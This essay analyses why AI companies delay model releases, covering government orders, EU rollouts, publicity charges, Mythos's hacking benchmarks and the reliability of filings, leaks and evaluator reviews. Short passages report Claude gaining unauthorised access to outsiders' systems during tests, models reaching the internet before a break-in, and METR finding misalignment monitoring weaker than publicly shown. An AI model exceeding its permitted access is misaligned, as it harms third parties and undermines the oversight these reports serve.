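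The White House denied that it had held anything back. After Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies". The official was right on paper. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, asks agencies to design a voluntary testing system and doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

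Both the administration and OpenAI had reasons to describe the request as they did. The administration had promised not to license AI models, so it benefited from calling the delay voluntary. OpenAI benefited from naming the government because customers were waiting for the model. But Altman gave his staff the same explanation before OpenAI made it public, so the company is less likely to have invented it for customers.

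It is also hard to call the request entirely voluntary, because Anthropic had refused a request twelve days earlier and received an order the same day. A person familiar with that case told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export office, made the threat fairly explicit when he told Congress that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026).

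### Could an outsider have told a voluntary hold from a compelled one?

Outsiders could verify the government pressure on Anthropic over its models in June, mainly because the company objected. It announced the order the same night. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter within a day. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, so people no longer had to rely on Anthropic's description.

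If Anthropic had instead announced that it was "pausing access while we review our safeguards", outsiders would probably have believed it until an employee talked or somebody leaked the letter. Customers would have seen two new models vanish late on a Friday, three days after launch, while the older ones kept working. A company that had just discovered a dangerous flaw might do the same. Employees could have noticed that the restriction depended on nationality, whereas a company worried about misuse would more likely restrict access by job.

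A company that agrees with an order, or wants credit for caution, has less reason to reveal the order than Anthropic had. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at Kessler's hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. So we can't assume that the orders we know about are the only ones.

Government requests are harder to detect. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview looked much like Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April. Each company gave a model with strong hacking abilities to a few trusted partners and told the public to wait. Outsiders could tell the two cases apart mainly because Anthropic had announced its restriction as its own decision, while OpenAI attributed its restriction to the government.

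A company's statement may also omit the pressure. After reports in late April that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos, Anthropic's spokesperson described "collaborative conversations" about bringing others in. Someone who read only that statement would not have learned that the government objected.

To look for hidden pressure, an outsider can check whether:

- Officials were meeting the company shortly before it changed its plans.
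- The government helped to choose who got access.
- The company set no technical condition for ending the delay, or met its condition and still waited.
- A competitor with a similar model changed its plans at the same time.

The last of these can mislead, because two companies may independently discover the same danger. It is more useful if the companies work under different governments and only one company slows down.

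### Compare release dates across borders

If a company releases a model in the United States but withholds it from the European Union, the most likely reason is legal. A model that is dangerous or disappointing in one place will usually be so in the other, but the laws differ.

For example, Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, and to more than 180 countries and territories on 10 May, but not to the EU. Language can't explain the EU's exclusion, because Bard worked in English and Google left out Ireland. In June Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Google's compliance with EU privacy law, said the company hadn't given it enough information about how Bard would protect people's data. Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, 64 days after the wider release, with more information and controls for users.

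Britain kept nearly the same privacy law after leaving the EU, yet people there could use Bard from the start, probably because the British authorities applied the law differently. Comparing the texts of two countries' laws is therefore not enough.

In July 2024, without waiting for a regulator to object, Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle pictures as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment there was "unpredictable". When it published the models that September, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU, although they could still use the text-only models from the same release. A chip shortage can't explain the difference, because people who download Llama supply their own chips. A worry about dangerous uses of pictures can't explain it either, because it would have applied to Americans as well.

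Fear of liability explains Meta's decision better than a ban does. But the company was also campaigning for looser European rules, and withholding a model is a way to pressure lawmakers. Where Meta withheld the model therefore shows that it was responding to European regulation, but not whether complying would have been difficult.

By 2026 an American rule was also giving some users access but not others. On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners. The model was the same for both groups, and serving a few more organisations would have taken few chips, so the difference in access was almost certainly for legal reasons.

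But the test would have failed two weeks earlier. Although the June order covered only foreign nationals, Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans too, so comparing countries would have shown no difference. A gap between countries is still good evidence of legal pressure, but finding no gap is only weak evidence against it.

Europe's rules have also become more expensive to break. The EU's powers to enforce its AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models were due to start on 2 August 2026. ComplianceHub.Wiki gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Take an invented company with a turnover of €50 billion, whose new model would bring in an extra €10 million a week in the EU. The largest possible fine is €1.5 billion. If releasing the model immediately carried a 10% chance of that fine, the expected cost would be

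0.1 × €1.5 billion = €150 million

or 15 weeks of the extra sales. The company might sensibly wait three months to remove the risk, even if no official had ever contacted it.

An outsider could look for this effect by comparing delays before and after August. If a company's models used to reach Europe two weeks after the United States and now take six, the extra four weeks may be due to the new powers. But a few launches won't be enough to tell, because companies also stagger releases to translate their products or spread demand.

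### When the law exists for safety

Governments may require tests because they fear that a model will help attackers, and a company that waits for the results may prevent harm. But a company with no interest in safety would also wait if the penalty for releasing early were large enough, so compliance is evidence that the rule worked but only weak evidence of the company's own motives.

We can learn more from what a company does beyond what the government requires. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its cyber safeguards. It also made the filters strict, knowing this would annoy customers. Both steps came before the June order, so they are better evidence of Anthropic's own concern than the filter it added afterwards, which by the company's own account stopped only routine defensive work.

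Cautious steps are harder to attribute to legal pressure when they come before a rule or other government action. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April, eight weeks before the executive order and three weeks before the reports that the White House opposed wider access. The leaked draft shows that Anthropic was already planning the restriction in March. OpenAI was also showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the government acted against Anthropic.

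A company may hold back a model because it expects new rules. By acting early, it can influence those rules, and it may prefer a standard that it already meets and its rivals don't. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the executive order. But those ten weeks began around 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic restricted the Preview. Anthropic and the government had already worked together on testing for nearly two years, so officials may have raised concerns in private, but nothing public suggests that they forced the April decision.

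Future delays will be harder to sort in this way if government testing becomes routine. Under the executive order, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. This review may add no delay if a company runs its own safety tests during those 30 days, but it could add the full month if the company finishes its tests first. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form". Once companies build the review into their schedules, an outsider will need to treat it as part of the normal release timeline.

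## Test the charge that the delay was publicity

Critics often suspect that an AI company delays a model, or talks about delaying it, to get publicity, because danger attracts attention. Anthropic faced this charge after it refused to release Mythos to the public in April 2026. Critics argue that a company gains from seeming to own something dangerous, and that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless after OpenAI withheld it in 2019. They also say that companies issue warnings close to when they raise money, and keep racing each other while issuing them.

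### The value of seeming dangerous

According to Claw Times, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the Guardian that Anthropic had written "a marketing post with purposely vague language" and might be trying to attract investment without scrutiny. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the restricted release, which Anthropic named Project Glasswing, "a fantastic PR move". In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes how the columnist Thomas Friedman interrupted his writing about the war with Iran to alarm millions of New York Times readers about the model.

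Anthropic got a lot of attention when it withheld Mythos, but it would also have made headlines by selling a model that beat its rivals, and it would have earned revenue too. Only the extra attention from withholding Mythos can count as a motive for withholding it.

Raising alarm about a model can also hurt the company that makes it. US officials opposed wider access to Mythos in April and forced Anthropic's two newest models off the market in June. They might have acted anyway, but a company that has called its model a danger to critical software will find it hard to object when a government restricts that model. Ben Thompson similarly asks in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want.

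### GPT-2 as a precedent

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user typed and was much less capable than today's models. It published only a small version, saying that people could use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus points out that several people behind the 2019 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later moved to Anthropic. He thinks they have followed the same routine, "Scare, hype, release," for seven years.

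The precedent shows that OpenAI's fears were exaggerated, which is weak evidence that they were fake. Suppose a sincere company holds back any model with a 10% chance of causing serious harm. Nine times out of ten, the model will look harmless afterwards. If a company withholds harmless models for publicity, the models will look harmless every time. One harmless model is only about 1.1 times as likely if the company wanted publicity as if it was sincere (1/0.9). Ten in a row would be almost three times as likely (1/0.9¹⁰ ≈ 2.9).

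Critics who say developers delay models for publicity have few cases to cite. If calling a model too dangerous to release were such effective publicity, some major developer would probably have done it between GPT-2 and Mythos, but none did. Anthropic's founders held back the first Claude in 2022, but they told hardly anyone, so the delay caused neither alarm nor hype.

Marcus also noted in June that the world had not ended, although two months earlier Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous to release. Defenders had spent those two months fixing software with Mythos, and the public version came with filters. We would expect nothing to happen whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary.

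### Announcements near a share sale

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published "When AI Builds Itself", which argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI. Scientific American noted that the post came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public, and not long after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion.

Some of the evidence Anthropic offered as a warning would also please investors. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years earlier. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

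To judge the coincidence of dates, we need to know how often it would happen by chance. Anthropic raises money constantly. In 2026 it had at least the funding round, the confidential filing, the public prospectus in October and the share sale in November. Suppose a company has four such events a year, evenly spaced, and makes announcements on random days:

| What counts as "close" to an event | Days covered | Share of the year |
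|---|---|---|
| Up to a week after | 28 | 8% |
| Up to two weeks before or after | 116 | 32% |
| Up to a month before or after | 244 | 67% |

The 4 June post meets the strictest definition, but the second row is a fairer comparison because critics would have been just as suspicious if Anthropic had published the post a week before the filing. If a publicity seeker would choose such a date 60% of the time, the timing is about twice as likely under the publicity theory as without it (60/32 ≈ 1.9). This is some evidence for the charge, but not enough to establish it alone.

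Timing also matters, because a company that wants a scare to raise its valuation should publish it before investors buy in. The June post came after the funding round and 24 weeks before the public could buy shares. The Mythos announcement fits the publicity theory better because, as Marcus observed, Anthropic's valuation rose sharply afterwards. However, the company's revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, which would have raised the valuation even without the announcement.

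The June post is also a poor test of why Anthropic delays models, because it didn't delay any. A company gives up almost nothing by calling for the option of a pause.

### Warning while racing

Five days after that post, Anthropic released Fable 5. Marcus accused it of racing everyone on the benchmarks while calling for a pause option that it would "probably never in a million years" use unilaterally. His prediction proved wrong before the end of the year. Anthropic paused some training that summer and postponed a pretraining run on its own in November. Marcus could fairly reply that the company kept selling models and doing research throughout.

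Racing shows that there is a limit to what Anthropic will give up for safety, but not that any particular delay was for publicity. A company loses more by waiting when the race is close, so the harder we think Anthropic is racing, the less plausible it is that a real delay was advertising.

Anthropic justifies racing by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be among those building it. This argument can justify almost any launch. Stratechery gives an example of how it can suit the company's interests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits that made it worse at helping people build advanced language models, saying it didn't want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, Anthropic agreed to pass such requests to an older model and tell the user. The limits would have hindered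 its competitors whether or not the safety reason was sincere.

Thompson sympathises with the cynics but thinks Anthropic really believes its safety arguments, which also suit its business. He finds this more worrying than cynicism, because people who are sure of their good intentions can justify a great deal. If he is right, we can infer very little about whether the company meant what it said from the fact that a delay helped its business.

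### A charge that no evidence could change

Some critics treat a cheap delay as theatre and an expensive one as brand-building. To see what is wrong with this, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a delay was for show, and is about to learn what it cost. Their present belief should be the average of the beliefs they might end up with:

belief now = chance it was cheap × belief if cheap + chance it was expensive × belief if expensive

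Suppose critics think there is a 50% chance that the delay was publicity, and that it is equally likely to have been cheap or expensive for the company. If learning that it was cheap would raise their estimate to 70%, learning that it was expensive should lower it to 30%, so that the two average 50%. If they would move to 70% either way, they should have believed 70% from the start, however likely each outcome was, and the cost is not evidence for them.

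The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that withholding Mythos was costly for Anthropic, because selling it would probably have pushed the company's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype* objects that he gave no source for that figure, which is a good objection. But the essay also suggests that the figure reads like "pure marketing for potential investors", which turns a claim that the delay was expensive into a reason to suspect hype.

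Anthropic's defenders can make the opposite mistake. If they dismiss the headlines, the higher valuation and the rise in its shares after the November delay as side effects, no benefit could ever count against the company. Both sides need questions whose answers could embarrass them:

| Question | Answer that suggests publicity | Answer that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company disclose the delay before disclosure was useful? | It first mentions the delay at a launch or share sale | It told staff, partners or regulators much earlier |
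| Are its claims specific enough to fail? | It calls the model "too dangerous" and gives no details | It names flaws and test results that others can check |
| Was the danger real? | Independent testers find nothing unusual | Independent testers find abilities that attackers would want |

### What Anthropic disclosed, and whether it could be wrong

Anthropic doesn't do especially well on the first question. It announced the restriction of Mythos on the day the news became useful to it, alongside a list of well-known partners. It could have been quieter. The security company XBOW says in *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) that it had been testing the model for about two months before it could share its results on 12 May. Similar private arrangements might have worked for some of the other organisations.

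One reply to the charge is that the March leak had already revealed the model and the plan for a cautious release. But the leaked draft was itself an announcement, so it doesn't rule out publicity as part of the plan. Another reply is that Anthropic had a reason to warn people widely, because software users needed to know to install updates faster.

On the second question, the early evidence was mixed. Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. But Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported on 7 April, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic kept the details secret. Khlaaf's complaint about vagueness was reasonable at that point.

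Anthropic gave outsiders two ways to check its claims. It described a few patched flaws in detail. For the flaws it kept secret, it published a hash of each report, which is a short code computed from the text. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute the hash. A match shows that Anthropic had written the report by the date it published the hash and hasn't changed it since, but not that the flaw is real.

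Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, gave more numbers. Mythos had reported 6,202 flaws in open-source software that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's totals with its public ledger about five months into the project. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings of all severities, and the ledger listed 2,736. Developers had fixed 202 of those listed, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245 and marked two as duplicates. On its dashboard, Anthropic claimed 421 fixes, more than twice the number in the ledger. Among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers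 rated 51.3% that way.

We can't tell from the ledger how many of the findings are real. If only the 202 fixed ones are, the share is 7%. If everything that Anthropic hasn't withdrawn or marked as a duplicate is real, the share is 91%, close to the 91.4% that Anthropic claims. Most of the reports are still waiting for volunteers, so there would probably be few fixes so far even if most of the findings were real. The exaggerated severity ratings are a more serious problem, because Anthropic relied on the most severe flaws to explain why Mythos was dangerous. Still, Garrity could find these discrepancies only because Anthropic had published figures that could be proved wrong.

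### Was Mythos really dangerous?

A hacker needs a vulnerability (a flaw in some software) and an exploit (a working attack that uses the flaw). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those exploits into complete attacks. They wrote this in May, after critics had challenged the claims about finding flaws, but Anthropic had already described elaborate exploits on 7 April, so it hadn't invented the concern in response to the critics.

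Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had the least commercial interest of the groups that tested the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of AISI's expert hacking challenges. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Mythos also took over an entire simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, an attack with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

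The simulated network had no defenders working to stop the attack, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In May, AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Kumail Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version took over the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

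Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models build exploits. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Some earlier comparisons made the two look equal because they used an older version of Mythos.

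The size of Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on the test. In *ExploitGym* (2026), models had two hours to build an exploit for each of 898 real flaws, with standard defences switched off. Mythos succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. The gap was far wider on ExploitBench. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems to find their weaknesses), reports that Mythos reached the most severe level of attack on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and GPT-5.5 on one or two. Anthropic supported the development of both tests, so AISI's results are more independent evidence, though they measure exploits less precisely.

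### What organisations with access found

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model found 271 security bugs in Firefox that the team fixed in a single release. The team rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April, the team fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March.

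Part of this increase came from the team's own work. Mozilla had built a system that ran many copies of a model at once and tested whether each suspected bug was real, and over 100 people contributed code. Mozilla had also found many bugs using that system with Opus 4.6. A bug with a high rating may not be enough by itself to take over somebody's browser, because Firefox has several layers of defence.

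Ziegler describes a more controlled comparison, in which XBOW allowed each model 80 actions to find and prove known flaws in open-source web applications. Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the source code. But it wasn't the best choice relative to estimated running costs, and it was worse than Opus 4.6 at judging whether a command was safe to run on a live website, with 77.8% accuracy against 81.2%.

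The curl project, whose software transfers data between computers, had the opposite experience from Mozilla. Of the five vulnerabilities Mythos reported, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a minor vulnerability. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, concluded on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the hype had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already scanned curl thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find. But by the end of June the security company AISLE had found six of curl's 18 most recently disclosed vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). If those flaws were in the code that Mythos scanned, it missed them.

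The model's abilities are also uneven in other ways. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested how well models find a common web flaw that lets one user open another's records. Mythos came 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws it found, although Semgrep scored it differently from the others.

### Could cheaper models do the same?

If cheap public models could find what Mythos found, keeping Mythos from hackers would achieve little. Critics tested this on two of Anthropic's published examples. One is a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, in which the program copies up to 400 bytes from the network into a space with only 96 bytes left. The other, a 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, is much subtler because it depends on a comparison that gives the wrong result when two numbers are about two billion apart.

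In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight small or cheap models the function that contained each flaw. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tried five models, including leading ones, with eight runs each. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* let GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 divide each file into chunks and examine them one at a time. Fort then ran six models through a simple scanner that read whole files and reviewed its own findings, in *System Over Model*.

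| Test | What the models saw | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort's first test | One function, with hints | 8 of 8 models found it | 1 of 8 fully explained it |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No complete answer in 40 runs | No complete answer in 40 runs |
| Vidoc Security | The file in chunks | Both models, every time | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| Fort's second test | The whole file, with repeated review | Found in 13 of 18 runs | No result reported |

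Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs and found it in all three of Vidoc's. Both used the same model, so the difference came from how they used it. This supports the critics' claim that a good system can make up for a weaker model.

But recognising a flaw is easier than finding one. When Fort showed six of his models a corrected version of the FreeBSD function, they reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs. At that rate, a model checking the roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel would raise over 23,000 false alarms. That estimate is too high, because newly corrected code looks a lot like faulty code, but it shows why a detection rate of 8 out of 8 means little on its own.

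Fort's second scanner did much better, raising only one false alarm in 18 runs on the corrected file. He then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the automatic review, and his team checked the most promising 30 to 40. FreeBSD's developers have confirmed at least one new bug. All the computing for the project cost less than $100. These results are the critics' best evidence, and they make it hard to argue that only a restricted model can find serious flaws.

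Anthropic's main stated concern was working exploits, and none of these experiments tested whether cheap models could build them. Fort asked models how they would attack the FreeBSD flaw. Some gave plausible plans, but he didn't try to run them.

AISLE, Semgrep, Vidoc and XBOW all sell security products, and each concluded that a model needs the kind of system it sells. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that Schneier, who cited AISLE's research when he called Mythos marketing hype, appears to be an official adviser to the company. These interests are a reason to prefer AISI's results, and to trust a company's findings most when they don't suit it, as with the false alarms Fort published.

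Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He may be nearly right for a fixed budget, because Epoch AI couldn't separate the model's skill from the surge in spending that came with Project Glasswing. Mythos was clearly better at exploiting vulnerabilities, and the evidence for that is much stronger. Anthropic probably exaggerated how much better its model was, but it had a real danger to worry about.

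A real danger would be enough to explain the delay, though Anthropic could still have wanted publicity, since the same ability that frightens a government also impresses investors. Publicity can explain only the time after the model was otherwise ready. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model, and it released one 18 days later. A sceptic might wonder how it developed "far stronger safeguards" so quickly, and Anthropic never defined the phrase. But if the May statement was true, a wish for attention can explain at most 18 of the 63 days that the public waited, and possibly none if Anthropic was still short of chips.

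## Weigh company statements, filings, leaks and testimony

Sources often disagree about why a company delayed a model, and most of them want you to believe a particular answer. Before relying on one, find out what it was in a position to know, what it gains if people believe it, and what it could lose by lying. Here are the common kinds of evidence, roughly from the most to the least reliable on the question of why a delay happened:

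| Kind of evidence | What the source usually knows | What it gains | What it risks by lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents from before any dispute | The schedule, and the reasons people gave at the time | Little, if the writer expected only colleagues to read them | Misleading colleagues who rely on them |
| Sworn testimony | Whatever the witness saw or heard | A win in court, or revenge | Prosecution for perjury |
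| Outside evaluators with inside access | What the company lets them see | Continued access | Their reputation for independence |
| Securities filings | Almost everything | A higher share price | Lawsuits from investors |
| System cards and risk reports (a company's published accounts of a model's tests and dangers) | Detailed test results | A reputation for care | Fines under state law |
| Former employees | Decisions made before they left | Vindication, or standing in a new job | Lawsuits and lost shares |
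| Anonymous leaks | Readers can't tell | Influence without responsibility | Very little |
| Executives' posts | Almost everything | Customers, recruits and favourable laws | Embarrassment, and lawsuits if investors relied on the post |
| Rivals' memos | Little more than other outsiders | The delayed company's customers | Almost nothing |

The ranking of sources depends on the claim. Executives know why they delayed a model, but their statements about motive rank low because nobody can easily contradict them. Their statements about specific dates deserve more trust, since hundreds of colleagues may know whether the dates are right. Internal documents are somewhat weaker evidence if thousands of employees receive them, because executives expect such messages to leak.

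Statements that hurt the speaker deserve extra weight. OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had noticed models reaching the internet weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The admission made the company look worse, so OpenAI had little reason to invent it.

Honest sources can still be wrong. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests. In August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The July count was too low, but nothing suggests that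 Anthropic knew that at the time.

### What a lie could cost

Investors have the strongest legal recourse against a false statement. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement misstated a fact that a reasonable investor would consider important, or left out such a fact when it was required. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't.

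Buyers can claim the difference between what they paid, up to the offering price, and what the shares were worth when they sold or sued. Anthropic raised $81 billion at $83 a share, so it sold roughly 976 million shares. Suppose that the real cause of the training delay in its prospectus was a disappointing model, and that the shares fell to $79 when this came out. The buyers could claim up to

976 million × ($83 − $79) ≈ $3.9 billion

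Anthropic could reduce this by proving that the shares fell partly for other reasons, and it would owe nothing to people who had sold at $83 or more.

This discourages lies that investors care about, such as citing security for a delay caused by a weak product or a chip shortage. It does much less to stop a company from exaggerating its concern for the public, because the exaggeration may not affect the share price.

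Executives risk less when they write posts. Investors who traded on a false post generally have to prove that the executive knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In 2018 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. He and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle with the regulator. A jury later cleared him in the investors' case, even though the judge had already ruled that the posts were untrue.

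California's SB 53 deals with safety claims directly. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also can't mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The ban took effect in January 2026, and it has several limits:

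- It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.
- A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A company that lied about delaying a model because it deletes customers' files would probably not break this rule. Lost share value doesn't count towards the billion, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2*.
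- The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes.
- Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as Mayer Brown (2025) and the text of the law explain. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

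Developers also write the frameworks that the law holds them to, so they can't be found in breach of commitments that those frameworks don't include. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic had created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding rules on internal use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

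A company would probably violate SB 53 if it said it was pausing training because of catastrophic risk but kept training as usual. It is much less clear whether a company would violate the law by announcing a real pause without mentioning that it was also short of chips. The omission might mislead people about the cause of the delay, but the company could still have accurately described how it managed the risk.

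### Employees who know more than they can say

Employees could expose a false reason for a delay if they can speak without being punished. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting problems or to use contracts to prevent them from reporting. According to the text on Counsel Stack, these employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk or that it has broken the law's rules for developers.

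The second ground matters more here because a company that pretends a commercial delay was for safety hasn't put anybody in danger. The employee would have to report a false statement. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the protection for such reports as the law's major success.

But the new protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who schedules chips may know that a "safety" delay was really a chip shortage, yet may not be covered. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that older state law still protects other employees who report violations. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects to the definition of catastrophic risk because it is hard to prove and lets companies argue that a report doesn't qualify.

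An employee who uses the reporting channels in SB 53 tells an official or a manager, not a journalist, so the public may hear nothing unless the attorney general acts.

Companies have also used money to keep former employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that they had signed. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which were often worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused anyway. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that allowed OpenAI to take the shares back. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.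 In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said it was removing them.

Such agreements make silence much less informative. Suppose ten former employees know that a company lied about a delay, and each would say so with a probability of 20%. The chance that all ten stay quiet is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

so their silence would be good evidence that there was no lie. If an agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking to 2%, all ten stay quiet 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), and we learn almost nothing from hearing no complaints. Anyone who relies on the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 should use something like the second figure.

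### What METR saw and the public didn't

Outside evaluators can read documents that employees can't share. METR, for example, has reviewed parts of several risk reports in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

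METR published a more worrying review on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

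A careful reader of the public report would therefore have overestimated how well Anthropic's monitoring worked. This is a reason to discount a company's public safety evidence somewhat, even if every sentence in it is true.

The review is also relevant to the pretraining delay that Amodei announced 41 days later. If Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked, the company had a good reason to want more time for security and alignment. That makes the safety explanation for the delay somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't show that the training run was otherwise ready to start.

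Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and clarified its method. But an evaluator who knows the company has this right may write more gently, even if the company never uses it. Anthropic had even more control over a summary of METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 in September. METR (2026) drafted the text, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version.

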